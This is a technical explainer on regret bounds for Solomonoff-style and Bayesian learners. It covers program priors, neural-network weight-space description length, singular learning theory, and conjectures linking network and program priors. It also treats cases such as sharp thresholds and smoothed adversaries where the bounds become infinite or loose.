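The prior here is uniform, so each of the 2^T strings has weight 2^(−T). For T = 1,000, an individual string has a limit of 1,000 bits. The prior doesn't explicitly favor simple rules, but they get more weight because the machine reads a program from left to right and may stop before the end. If it reads only the first 100 bits to compute a rule, the other 900 can take any values, so 2^900 strings compute the same rule. Their share of the prior is 2^900/2^1,000 = 2^(−100). A 120-bit rule has a share of 2^(−120), which is about a million times smaller.

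The bound for the 100-bit rule is therefore 100 bits, just as it would be under a prior that explicitly gave short programs more weight. As with the 64 interchangeable bird rules, bits that make no difference don't add to the bound. T does not appear in it, as long as T is large enough. Bushnaq stresses this redundancy because many readers who know the theory had missed it, and he writes that missing it left him confused about learning for years. He does not expect his results on programs to be new.

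### Limits on time and memory

Even with finitely many programs, the learner would have to wait for programs that never finish. Bushnaq therefore gives the machine a fixed amount of memory and stops every program after t steps. The mixture is then computable, but the true rule μ may need more time or memory than the machine allows. The bound survives with a different comparator. For every program g that runs within the limits,

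expected total log loss of the mixture ≤ K(g) + expected total log loss of g

The loss of g is the loss of μ plus the divergence of g from μ, summed over all the inputs. Suppose g is 500 bits long and diverges from μ by 0.01 bits per label. The mixture's extra loss over μ is then at most 510 bits after 1,000 labels and 10,500 after a million. For a more accurate program that is 5,000 bits long and diverges by 0.001 bits per label, the limit is 5,001 bits after 1,000 labels and 6,000 after a million. The bound holds for both programs, so the shorter one gives the lower limit up to half a million labels, and the longer one does after that.

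An input shift can raise this limit, though it could not when μ was one of the hypotheses. If g is a shortcut that works only on familiar photographs, its divergence from μ will rise sharply when unfamiliar ones appear. The learner is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best efficient program on the inputs that occur, but even that program may predict poorly. Experience suggests that efficient predictors exist for many real problems, but Bushnaq says he doesn't know why.

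Changing the machine now slows the programs down, as well as raising the limit by the length of a simulator as before. Bushnaq cites a known result that a program with t steps on one machine needs at most a constant times t · log₂ t steps on another, while memory grows only by a constant factor. For a million steps, that is about 20 million times the constant. If the new machine allows that much time and the extra memory, the bound still holds with the higher limit. Bushnaq expects the simulator to be short for most machines people would consider.

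The remaining obstacle is the number of programs, about 10³⁰ when T = 100, because the learner has to run each one on every input. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a gradual version that runs all programs in parallel and gives a fraction 2^(−n) of the time to those that begin with a particular n bits. It can compete with any program that is both short and fast, but its running time grows exponentially with that program's length.

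### Why should short programs get more weight?

A bound of K(μ) bits is useful only if K(μ) is small, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the world's rules are short. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if a computable source generates the data, the learner's expected log loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor, computable or not, by at most the source's complexity plus a constant. But they call this framing weak, both philosophically and in practice, because the complexity may be high. The data also may not come from a computable source. Sterkenburg quotes a statistician's quip that nature, as far as he knows, isn't subject to the limits on computation that bind statisticians.

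Whether a description is short also depends on the language. Any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, because one can always design a language in which a hypothesis of weight w has a description of about log₂(1/w) bits. For example, a learner that gives the background rule twice the prior weight of the feet rule is using a language in which the background rule is one bit shorter.

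Sterkenburg goes further and argues that simplicity adds nothing to the main guarantee. The learner converges on every computable source because every hypothesis has positive weight. Any positive weights would be enough, even if the background rule had a billion times the weight of the feet rule. He also notes that the same family of learners has other mathematical descriptions that don't refer to short programs.

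Sterkenburg is right about convergence in the limit, but the weights affect the bound on total error. Making the feet rule's weight a billion times smaller adds about 30 bits to its bound. A universal prior can be just as lopsided. Consider a machine that inspects the first 1,000 bits of each program. If they are all ones, it runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would, and otherwise it applies the background rule. The machine is universal, since it can run any program that has 1,000 ones added to the front. But a learner that uses it starts with almost all its weight on the background rule, and photographs on which the two rules agree never shift weight from one to the other. If the feet rule is true, a bird out of its usual setting shifts the balance by about 2.5 bits on average, so the learner needs about 400 such birds before it stops following the background.

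Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the bound doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors in the first m predictions. They still hold that prediction works for any choice of machine, since changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant.

They show that no such constant exists for an agent that also acts. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, however foolish, and any small positive number ε, they construct a universal prior that gives weight 1/2 to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Ordinary universal induction gets weight ε/2. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never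 changes their relative weights. With ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent remains 99% sure that deviating would end all reward. It therefore expects less than 0.01 from deviating, and follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

The agent's predictions may be excellent all the same. A passive learner gets the photographs that distinguish two rules from outside, and its total prediction error is bounded. AIXI chooses its own actions, and under this prior it never takes the one that would reveal its mistake. Leike and Hutter note that adding a drive to explore can reduce the problem.

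### Comparison with rivals that someone could have written

Ebtekar and colleagues try to justify the method without assuming that the world is simple. They ask how another predictor could do better than the learner, which depends on the learner's background information, q. This might include everything on a computer and on the web. Their version of Solomonoff induction still generates programs by tossing coins, but the programs can read q. If q includes the web, a short program can fetch the text of *Hamlet*, but without the web the program has to contain the play.

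Let x be any sequence of data and p the code of a rival predictor. The information that p holds about x beyond q is

I(p : x) = learner's total log loss on x − its total log loss if it could also read p

Their Theorem 3 is then

learner's total log loss on x − rival's total log loss on x ≤ I(p : x) + constant

where the constant depends only on the reference machine. The reason is short. A learner that could read p could also run it, so its loss would be at most the rival's plus a constant. The actual learner's loss exceeds that learner's by I(p : x), by definition.

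If the data are 1,000 random labels and the rival's code contains them, the rival loses nothing and the learner loses about 1,000 bits, but I(p : x) is also about 1,000 bits. The older bound, which uses the length of the rival's shortest description, would give a similar figure. If the rival's code instead includes a billion random digits as a seed, the older bound is at least about a billion bits, whereas I(p : x) is small because the digits contain no information about the data.

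The researchers show that the length of the program that generates a rival p limits how informative p can be. If the program has r bits and access to q and to random numbers, the average of I(p : x) is at most r plus a constant. This bound can be small even for a neural network whose weights fill an enormous file. If a 10,000-bit script can train the network from data and software already in q, the learner's regret against that network averages at most about 10,000 bits. The theorem limits how much better than the learner anyone else could do from the same starting point, but it doesn't ensure that the learner will predict well.

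This approach also offers an answer to the question of which machine to use. If q contains interpreters for all the languages we know, a program in any of them needs only a few extra bits to locate its interpreter. A reference machine is still needed, and the researchers suggest one that everybody could agree on and that makes the constants in their proofs small. That would rule out the machine with the 1,000 ones, but the choice would rest on agreement about which machines are sensible, not on a theorem. Sterkenburg had already written that arguments for a preferred machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

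Sterkenburg also objects when supporters call Solomonoff induction a gold standard that real systems should approximate. He argues that every computable method counts as an approximation to it, given a suitable machine and suitable limits on computation, so the advice excludes nothing. Every such approximation also loses the guarantee for all computable patterns. He would rather have designers study the assumptions built into their own algorithms and ask which data suit them. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their learner is an ideal that assumes unlimited computing power. They regard it as a baseline and suggest that practical systems aim for a similar regret bound against rivals that need much less computation. Theorem 3 doesn't show that a computable learner can achieve such a bound.

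The theorem also applies only to log loss. If the learner must guess each bit rather than assign probabilities, Putnam's recipe yields a sequence on which every guess is wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence, so its advantage over the learner grows without limit, even though its code contains almost no information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the recipe relies on the learner's incomputable probabilities, and they doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally.

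When inputs shift, it matters whether past data count as background information or as part of the sequence. Suppose the learner has seen a long run of zeros and the next bit is 1. If the zeros were part of the sequence, the probability the learner gave to a 1 tends to zero as the run gets longer, so its loss on that bit can be very large. If the learner starts afresh with the zeros stored as background information q, that probability stays above some fixed positive level, and Theorem 3 limits the regret on the new data alone. But a learner that restarts for each of 100 tasks can incur the regret 100 times, so Ebtekar and colleagues prefer continuous learning when the goal is to minimize total loss.

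They also propose a use for the ideal learner in cases like the bird example. If it would classify a web-footed bird in a wood correctly from the same training data and background information, a classifier that relies on the water has a flaw that a better general algorithm might fix. If the ideal learner would make the same mistake, the information is insufficient, and we would need to work out what we know about birds that is missing from it and add that. Nobody can run the ideal learner to find out which case applies, so in practice we have to rely on a mathematical argument or an approximation.

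## What does the bound say about neural network weights?

A neural network computes its predictions from an input and a set of adjustable numbers called weights. Bushnaq considers a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all possible settings of these weights. Ordinary training at best approximates such a learner. The Bayesian learner's total error obeys a bound like the one for programs, but with a volume in place of program length. This volume is the share of weight settings whose predictions almost exactly match those of some good network on every possible input.

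### From single programs to regions of weights

Let the network have d weights, each between −L/2 and L/2, with a uniform prior over all settings. The letter w now stands for a whole setting of the network's weights, not for the prior weight of a hypothesis, and f(y|x, w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives label y on input x. A single setting has prior probability zero, so it cannot serve as the comparator. But a tiny change in the weights usually changes the predictions only slightly, so Bushnaq groups each reference network w* with its near-copies. A setting w belongs to the group if, for every allowed input x and both labels y,

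|log₂ f(y|x, w) − log₂ f(y|x, w*)| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.01, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.007. The weight-space description length is

C(w*, ε) = −log₂(the group's share of the prior's volume)

If the group fills one part in 1,024 of the volume, C is 10 bits. Suppose a network has a million weights, and its predictions stay within ε as long as 100 specific weights each stay within a particular tenth of their range. Then C is 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits. The other 999,900 weights add nothing to C, just as program bits that the machine never reads add nothing to K.

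Bushnaq's bound for networks, which holds for any n inputs, any w* and any ε, is

expected total log loss of the mixture ≤ C(w*, ε) + nε + expected total log loss of w*

The proof starts from the same identity as for finite classes, with an average over the prior in place of the sum:

ξ₁(y₁|x₁) ⋯ ξₙ(yₙ|xₙ) = prior-average of f(y₁|x₁, w) ⋯ f(yₙ|xₙ, w)

No setting contributes a negative amount, so dropping every setting outside the group can only lower the right-hand side. Inside the group, each factor is at least 2^(−ε) times the corresponding factor for w*, so the whole product is at least 2^(−nε) times the product for w*. The group's share of the prior is 2^(−C(w*, ε)). Therefore

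ξ₁(y₁|x₁) ⋯ ξₙ(yₙ|xₙ) ≥ 2^(−C(w*, ε)) · 2^(−nε) · f(y₁|x₁, w*) ⋯ f(yₙ|xₙ, w*)

Taking the negative base-2 logarithm gives the bound for each sequence, and averaging over the labels that μ might produce gives Bushnaq's version. The bound doesn't require a distribution over inputs because the definition of the group covers every possible input.

Bushnaq notes that the argument also works for other priors, such as Gaussian ones. Ruling out some inputs may also tighten the bound. For example, if an image classifier will never receive images above a certain brightness, a weight that matters only for such images becomes free to vary, and C can fall.

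### One unit with one threshold

The smallest useful example has a single weight. Suppose each photograph comes with a score x between 0 and 1 for how webbed the bird's feet are, and the network is one logistic unit with a fixed slope of 100:

probability of "water bird" = 1/(1 + e^(−100(x − w)))

The weight w is the threshold at which the two labels are equally likely. For an input 0.05 above w, the probability of "water bird" is 0.993. The prior on w is uniform from 0 to 1, and the reference network has w* = 0.5.

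Moving the threshold by a small distance Δ changes the logarithm of either label's probability by at most 100Δ in nats, or 144Δ in bits. The change almost reaches this limit for a label to which the unit assigns a very low probability, such as "water bird" at x = 0. So for ε = 1/1,000,000 the group contains the thresholds within about 0.0000000069 of w*. Their total prior probability is 0.0000000139, so C is about 26.1 bits. Over a million labels, nε adds one bit. The learner's total log loss therefore exceeds that of w* by at most 27.1 bits, for any million scores in any order.

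A looser tolerance makes C smaller but adds more to the bound for each label. With a million labels, setting ε = 0.01 reduces C to 12.8 bits but makes nε 10,000. The best choice is ε = 1.44/n, which lowers the bound by less than a tenth of a bit compared with ε = 1/n. For a thousand labels the bound is 17.1 bits, and each thousandfold increase in labels adds ten bits.

### The same result from the Q version

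Bushnaq's bound is the special case of the general comparison in which the distribution Q over hypotheses is uniform over the group. Each member's loss per label is at most ε higher than that of w*, so the Q-average total loss is at most the total loss of w* plus nε. The divergence of Q from the uniform prior equals C(w*, ε). Adding this divergence to the limit on the Q-average loss gives the bound.

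Kakade and Ng had used the Q version for continuous weights in 2004, with a different Q. Their formula for logistic regression, quoted earlier, extends to other models whose prediction depends on a weighted sum θ·x of the input features. Only the last term changes, to

(d/2) · ln(1 + ncν²/d)

where ν² is still the prior variance of each of the d weights, and c is a cap on the curvature of the log loss, meaning its second derivative as θ·x varies. For logistic regression c = 1 is enough. For linear regression, which predicts a number with Gaussian noise of variance σ², c is 1/σ². In the earlier case of ten weights and a thousand examples, the penalty of 28 nats stays the same for linear regression with σ = 1 but rises to 51 with σ = 0.1, because small errors in the weights cost more when the data have little noise. Kakade and Ng also prove that for linear regression with ν = σ = 1, an adversary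 can force any prediction method to pay essentially the same penalty, so the logarithmic growth is unavoidable.

Their Q is a Gaussian of width s centred on θ. A draw from Q is as likely to push θ·x up as down, so the first-order effects on the loss cancel on average. What remains depends on the curvature and is at most cs²/2 per label. The best width is

s² = dν²/(d + ncν²)

For large n, this width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Every weight vector in Bushnaq's group must match w* on every input, which rules out such cancellation, so the group's width has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. For logistic regression, this makes the penalty grow like d · ln n instead of (d/2) · ln n. With ten weights and a million examples, those leading terms are about 138 and 69 nats.

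The cancellation also improves the limit for the single threshold. If Q is uniform over the thresholds within 0.000035 of w*, the total excess is at most 14.5 bits over a million labels, for any scores and any labels. The 27.1-bit limit is therefore valid but almost twice as large as necessary. Some older bounds on log loss had a related problem. *Logistic Regression* (2018) notes that they measured a class by how many predictors it takes to approximate every member at every point, and that such bounds can be vacuous even for well-behaved classes.

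### Closeness on average, and closeness everywhere

Singular learning theory also measures a volume of weights, but it uses average loss. Let V(ε) be the share of the prior whose divergence from the true rule μ, averaged over the training distribution, is below ε. Under mild conditions this volume follows a simple law for small ε:

V(ε) ≈ constant · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The number λ is the learning coefficient. Its multiplicity, the whole number m, has a smaller effect, so −log₂ V(ε) grows roughly like λ · log₂(1/ε). A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance decreases, and the data need to determine less about the weights.

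λ is d/2 when every weight has a separate effect, but neural networks usually have redundant weights and a smaller λ. Suppose two weights a and b, each uniform from −1 to 1, affect the predictions only through their product, and the true product is zero. The product is within 0.001 of zero for 0.79% of the settings, which adds 7.0 bits to the bound. If each weight had to be within 0.001 of zero separately, this would add 19.9 bits.

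Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to description length. They consider a code that first describes a network to a tolerance proportional to 1/n and then describes the data using that network's probabilities. Networks whose near-copies fill more of the weight space get shorter descriptions. If the data are i.i.d. and the problem is realizable, the code exceeds the best possible length by

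λ · log n − (m − 1) · log log n + a term that stays bounded

The researchers also estimated a local version of λ for the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights, and compressed the same models until their loss rose by a set amount. Models with a larger estimate were generally harder to compress. For quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, the relation was linear over a large part of training. This is useful evidence for the estimates, which can't be checked directly because nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large transformer. But both measurements depend on average loss, so neither measures C.

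The single threshold shows how much the two kinds of volume can differ. Suppose μ is the unit with w* = 0.5 and training scores are uniform from 0 to 1. The table gives the number of bits needed under three definitions of closeness, at a tolerance of one millionth of a bit.

| What must stay within the tolerance | Largest shift of the threshold | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of both labels, on every input | 0.0000000069 | 26.1 |
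| Divergence from μ, on every input | 0.000024 | 14.4 |
| Divergence from μ, averaged over training inputs | 0.00012 | 12.1 |

The first row is C(w*, ε) and the last is −log₂ V(ε). Most of the gap between them comes from rare labels rather than input shift. C requires a match even on labels that almost never occur, while a divergence weights each label by its probability. Requiring a small divergence on every input instead of on average adds only 2.3 bits.

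That changes if the training inputs miss the scores near the threshold. Suppose every training photograph has a score below 0.4, and the tolerance is 0.0001 bits. Every threshold from about 0.46 to 1 now passes the average test, because units with these thresholds all predict "land bird" almost with certainty on such photographs. They make up 54% of the prior, so −log₂ V(ε) is 0.9 bits. It rises to 11.1 bits if the same tolerance must hold on every input, and C is 19.5. If photographs with scores between 0.4 and 1 start to arrive, the predictor still has to learn where the threshold is, and it incurs extra loss while doing so.

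If w* is the true rule, C(w*, ε) is at least as large as −log₂ V(ε), though Bushnaq wrongly concludes at one point that it would tend to be smaller. He observes that a solution which generalises to new distributions also generalises within the old one, while the reverse often fails. This is right, but it implies the opposite of his conclusion. If a setting's log-probabilities are within ε of μ's on every input, its divergence from μ is at most ε on every input, and so is its average divergence. Bushnaq's group therefore lies inside the set that singular learning theory measures, so its volume is no larger, and a smaller volume means more bits.

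If w* is not the true rule, C(w*, ε) can be smaller than −log₂ V(ε). For example, if no network comes within ε of μ even on average, V(ε) is zero and −log₂ V(ε) is infinite, while C(w*, ε) can still be finite. This is possible because V(ε) is defined by distance from μ and C(w*, ε) by distance from w*. If both are measured from w*, C(w*, ε) is again at least as large as −log₂ V(ε).

Bushnaq also asks whether C follows a power law, with some coefficient λ′ in place of λ. It does for the threshold, where the group's width is proportional to ε, so λ′ is 1. By comparison, λ is 1/2 when the training scores are uniform from 0 to 1. It is unknown whether large networks behave as simply. He suggests estimating C by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which samples weights near a trained network. Researchers already use this method to estimate λ. One difficulty is that a finite sample of inputs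 can prove that a setting fails the every-input test, but not that it passes.

### Could a network's prior match a program prior?

The bounds for programs and networks have the same form but may give very different numbers. A rule with a 100-bit program could take up a tiny share of a network's weight space. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) places the codes of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in a continuous space of noisy codes that a machine may misread. It then studies their learning coefficients in that space. Bushnaq instead asks whether a learner over networks and a learner over programs can each do nearly as well as the other, and states a conjecture for each direction.

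Conjecture 1 says that programs can match networks. If the program learner has enough time and memory to run the network, then

expected total log loss of the program learner ≤ C(w*, ε) + A + n(ε + ε′) + expected total log loss of w*

where A is the length of a program that describes the network's architecture and ε′ allows for rounding the weights. A program could begin with a simulator of the network and read the weights from the bits that follow. Under a uniform prior those bits are random, so they produce random weights, and a share of about 2^(−C(w*, ε)) of them land in the group around w*. Bushnaq guesses that something like this conjecture is true.

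Conjecture 2 is the reverse. For any program g that runs within the machine's limits,

expected total log loss of the network learner ≤ K(g) + B + nε + expected total log loss of g

where B is the number of bits it takes to make the network imitate the machine. If both conjectures held, switching from programs to networks would be little more than a change of programming language, apart from the terms in ε.

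Bushnaq thinks Conjecture 2 is false in general. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials acts much like one over programs. The natural fix is to restrict the conjecture to architectures that can imitate a time- and memory-limited computer. Recurrent networks, which feed their state back in at each step, can do this. So can transformers, the architecture behind most language models, if they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that leading model classes are moving quickly towards such general computation.

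Bushnaq at first expected this ability to be enough, but he could not complete a proof even for transformers that write out their steps. The difficulty is that a network's unused weights still act on signals, unlike the unread bits of a program, so the imitation has to work whatever values those weights take. His attempts kept producing a factor greater than 1 in front of K(g).

Multiplying the number of bits by a factor matters more as programs get longer, while an added constant such as B matters less. Suppose each program bit is stored in the sign of one weight, and a second weight must also have a particular sign to keep a spare weight from interfering. A 500-bit program then fixes 1,000 signs, so its share of the prior is 2^(−1,000) instead of 2^(−500).

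Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, which finds that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. He argues that calling the resulting prior over functions a proxy for Solomonoff's is not very useful, or even meaningful. A proof of Conjecture 2 would at least give the comparison a definite meaning, since B would limit how much the network learner could lose by using its own prior. But this limit would be of practical interest only if B were modest, and the conjecture doesn't give its size.

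### Transformers with an interpreter inside

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, show that transformers can have a prior that closely tracks program length, if someone designs it for the purpose. They work with two-part codes, in which a sender transmits a network and then the labels, encoded with that network's probabilities. The total length is

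log₂(1/prior probability of the network) + total log loss of the network

The length of a two-part code is the right-hand side of the regret bound for a single comparator, so a Bayes mixture with the same prior has a total log loss no larger than the length of the shortest two-part code.

Their construction puts a program z in the prompt, encoded in the adjustable embeddings (lists of numbers) of extra tokens at the start of the input. The remaining weights act as an interpreter that runs z on the rest of the input. The researchers generate these weights with ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights. The interpreter can run for more steps if the network has more layers, and can use more memory if the context is longer. The prior gives probability 2^(−|z|) to the network that encodes z, where |z| is the program's length, and zero to every network that encodes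 no program.

With this prior, the shortest code for any set of labels is at most a constant longer than the shortest one built on programs with the same limits on time and memory. As those limits grow, its length comes within a constant of the shortest possible two-part code. This doesn't prove Conjecture 2, because the preference for short programs comes from the prior that Shaw and colleagues wrote down, not from a uniform prior over weights.

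Their second theorem uses a more natural prior, an independent mixture of Gaussians for each weight, with settings that training can adjust. The code length is now a Q-average loss plus the divergence of Q from the prior, as in the Q version of the regret bound. For prompt positions after the end of the program, they set Q equal to the prior, so those positions add nothing to the divergence. The interpreter's weights add a fixed amount, and the program adds |z| bits. This works because every layer uses the same weights, so extra computing time adds no weights to describe, and whole groups of weights share one prior, so extra memory adds no prior settings.

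Shaw and colleagues also worked out the effect of removing these features. For a 500-bit program and a prompt with room for a million program symbols, the description takes at most about 520 bits, plus a constant, if the sender can choose the prompt length for each problem and store the embeddings in a few discrete values. The extra 20 bits encode the prompt length. Without the discrete values, the bound becomes a multiple of 500 bits, which resembles the factor that Bushnaq could not remove. If the prompt length is also fixed, the bound grows in proportion to the full million positions. If each layer also has its own weights, the bound grows with the total number of weights in the network.

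However, those limits apply to describing one particular setting of the weights. A Bayes mixture adds up the prior probability of all the settings that make the same predictions, so its penalty could be much smaller. The analysis therefore leaves Conjecture 2 open for uniform priors.

A good prior also does not ensure that training will find the short description. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A transformer with ordinary training got every training example right but only 56.4% of the test examples that required it to generalise to other lengths. Training with the Gaussian-mixture objective from random weights raised this to 60.4%, and the resulting network took about 2.8 million bits to describe. When training started from weights made with ALTA, the network took about 870 bits to describe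 and got every test example right. The objective strongly favours this second network, so training from random weights failed because the search did not find such a network. In a simpler task, the adjustable prior collapsed to a single peak, whereas the short description needed several narrow ones.

The researchers are also cautious about their guarantees because the additive constant may be large for any real dataset, and because a transformer that strictly imitates a Turing machine wastes its ability to do arithmetic and work in parallel.

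### Small weights and short programs

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, finds a close link between program length and the size of weights, without a specially designed prior. He studies transformers that apply one block repeatedly, with an unlimited context and weights restricted to multiples of a fixed step. For a function of Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest total weight size that can compute it, measured in steps, approaches

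K / log₂ K

as K grows. For K = 1,000,000, the formula gives about 50,000 steps, which corresponds to 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size. Each one stores about 20 bits, nearly all of them in its position among the zeros. Weight decay, a standard part of training, pushes weights towards zero, so the result suggests a reason why it might favour simple functions. But the theorem concerns the best possible network and doesn't show that training reaches it.

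Musat's results about the whole prior, rather than the smallest network, are mostly negative. Suppose all weights are drawn independently from one distribution, and the number of weights grows without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network below any fixed weight size tends to zero. If that expected number stays finite, almost no network drawn ever produces output. So this kind of prior cannot keep a fixed share of its probability on small working networks, whereas a program prior does keep one on short programs.

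This doesn't refute Conjecture 2 for networks that can imitate a computer. A simple function might still occupy a large share of the weight space because big networks can compute it with most of their weights active but making no difference to the output. Musat leaves open whether priors with unlimited numbers of nonzero weights lead to a sensible prior over programs.

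## When is the bound infinite or too large to use?

The logistic unit with a slope of 100 changes gradually from "land bird" to "water bird", and its weight-space description length C(w*, ε) is about 26 bits. If the change is abrupt, C is infinite, and a Bayesian learner can incur one bit of loss on every label forever. For a large network, C may be finite but so large that the bound is no better than guessing until the learner has seen billions of labels.

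### A sharp threshold

Each photograph again has a score between 0 and 1 for how webbed the bird's feet are. Birds that score above some true threshold are water birds, and the rest are land birds. Every label is correct. The learner's hypotheses are all the sharp thresholds from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior.

Each label rules out the thresholds on one side of the score. Suppose the first photograph has a score of 0.3 and the label "land bird". Only thresholds from 0.3 to 1 fit, and the learner had given that label a probability of 0.7. A water bird with a score of 0.8 then leaves the thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8, and the learner had given this label a probability of 0.5/0.7. The product of the two probabilities is 0.5, which is the length of the remaining interval. The same cancellation happens at every step, so after any number of labels

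total log loss = −log₂(length of the interval of thresholds that fit every label)

The loss therefore depends only on how close the scores come to the true threshold. If the scores are i.i.d. and uniform, the nearest of N scores on each side is about 1/N away, so the interval is about 2/N long. For a threshold well inside the range, the expected loss is log₂ N − 0.6 bits, or 9.4 bits after a thousand photographs and 19.3 after a million. The expected loss has no upper limit, but it grows by only one bit each time the amount of data doubles.

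Suppose that someone picks the photographs so that each score is the midpoint of the remaining interval. If the true threshold is 1/3, the scores are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on. The learner gives each label a probability of one half, so it loses one bit on every label. After a thousand labels it has lost 1,000 bits instead of 9.4, even though the true rule was among its hypotheses. The limit of log₂(1/w) still holds, but it is infinite because any single threshold has a prior weight w of zero.

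C(w*, ε) is infinite for the same reason. Any other threshold w gives the opposite label to every score between w and w*. For those scores, one threshold gives probability 1 to a label that the other gives probability 0, so their log-probabilities differ by an infinite amount. The group of near-copies then contains only w* itself, which has no volume. Labelling noise doesn't help, because with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the log-probabilities between the thresholds still differ by 3.17 bits. Any smaller tolerance again leaves only w*, and a larger one would add more than 3 bits per label to the bound, while a learner that always predicts one half loses only 1 bit per label.

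A steep but finite slope adds little to C. Each tenfold increase in the slope of the logistic unit adds 3.3 bits, so at a tolerance of a millionth of a bit, C is only 39.4 bits even for a slope of a million. The prior also matters. A short program can compute the number 1/3, so a prior over programs gives that threshold positive weight, and the total loss on the bisecting scores is then at most the program's length in bits. This doesn't apply to most thresholds, because no program computes them.

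### Littlestone dimension and VC dimension

Every learner loses at least one bit per label under this bisection. As with the ten species, the adversary can show the midpoint of the remaining interval each time and reveal whichever label the learner thought less likely, because some threshold fits either label.

The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number d for which an adversary can choose d inputs in turn, each depending on the labels before it, so that every possible sequence of d labels fits some hypothesis in the class. If some hypothesis fits all the labels, the best deterministic guesser makes exactly d mistakes in the worst case. The dimension is 10 for the 1,024 rules about ten species and infinite for sharp thresholds.

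The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is similar, except that the inputs don't depend on the labels. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Sharp thresholds can give a single score either label, but no threshold makes the bird at 0.3 a water bird and the one at 0.7 a land bird, so their VC dimension is only 1. Under i.i.d. sampling, a class is learnable if its VC dimension is finite, so thresholds are about as easy to learn as a class can be. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011) use thresholds in *Online Learning* to show how much the two dimensions can differ.

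If the labels need not fit any hypothesis, we can count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best hypothesis. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) cites the result that the smallest achievable excess over T inputs is about √(Littlestone dimension × T), up to logarithmic factors.

A museum with no malicious intent would also concentrate the scores around the threshold if it sent in only the specimens its own staff couldn't classify.

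### Inputs of any size

A gradual model can also have an infinite C if its inputs have no upper limit. For example, suppose a unit has one weight w between −1 and 1 and gives "water bird" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), with w* = 0.5. Changing the weight by δ changes the log-odds by δx, and when x is large, nearly all of that change is in the log-probability of the unlikely label. For any nonzero δ, however small, the difference exceeds ε at some x, so again only w* stays within ε for every input.

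At a tolerance of a millionth of a bit, C is 30.4 bits if no input is larger than 1,000 and 40.4 bits if the limit is a million. This increase grows in proportion to the number of weights. For a logistic model with a million weights, allowing inputs ten times as large adds about 3.3 million bits to C.

With a single weight, C overstates the problem. When x is huge, the unit assigns one label a probability close to 1, and so does every other unit whose weight has the same sign. These units differ only in how small a probability they assign to the other label, which almost never occurs. The learner's expected extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

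This problem does occur with two weights. If the log-odds are w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and someone sends inputs with x₁ = Rs and x₂ = −R, the log-odds become R(w₁s − w₂). The score s then has a threshold at w₂/w₁, and R scales the slope. The sender can make the threshold arbitrarily sharp by raising R, then choose values of s that repeatedly bisect the range of possible thresholds. Kakade and Ng's bound for logistic regression avoids this by assuming that every input has length at most 1.

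### Ruling out some inputs

C becomes finite in both cases if we can exclude the inputs that make it infinite, since it only has to cover inputs the learner might receive. For the sharp threshold, suppose the true value is 0.5 and no bird scores within 0.01 of it. All the thresholds in that gap then make identical predictions, and they make up 2% of the prior. C is 5.6 bits, even with ε = 0, so the learner's total loss is at most 5.6 bits for any number of photographs.

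If the scores are stored to 32 binary places, bisection has to stop after 32 bits. The largest number in the usual 32-bit floating-point format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which makes C about 148 bits for the unit with one weight. That is finite, but 148 bits for each weight of a large network would make C far too large to be useful.

Excluding inputs doesn't change the learner's predictions, but anyone relying on the bound has to know that every future input belongs to the allowed set. This requires less than knowing the deployment distribution, since the frequency and order of inputs don't matter. Some restrictions are easy to enforce. For example, a program can reject any image above a given brightness. A gap around the threshold is harder to guarantee, because we would need to know that we will never receive a photograph of a borderline bird, such as a new species with half-webbed feet.

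### Inputs that nobody can aim exactly

Smoothed online learning makes a milder assumption. In each round, an adversary who knows the full past still acts, but chooses a distribution for the next input instead of the input itself. The distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning its density is at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution at every point. If the base is uniform from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.01, the adversary has to spread each input's distribution over at least a hundredth of the range.

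For the sharp threshold, this is enough to stop the endless loss. The chance that a given score lands within a distance t of the true threshold is at most 2t/σ. Over N scores, the chance that any of them does is at most 2Nt/σ, and the remaining interval can't be shorter than t unless one does. It follows that

expected total log loss ≤ log₂(2N/σ) + 1.44 bits

With σ = 0.01 and a million photographs, the limit is 29 bits, compared with the million bits that exact bisection would cost.

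A similar result holds for any class with a finite VC dimension, even if the labels are arbitrary. As stated in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025), it is

expected extra mistakes over T inputs ≤ √(T · VC dimension · log(T/σ))

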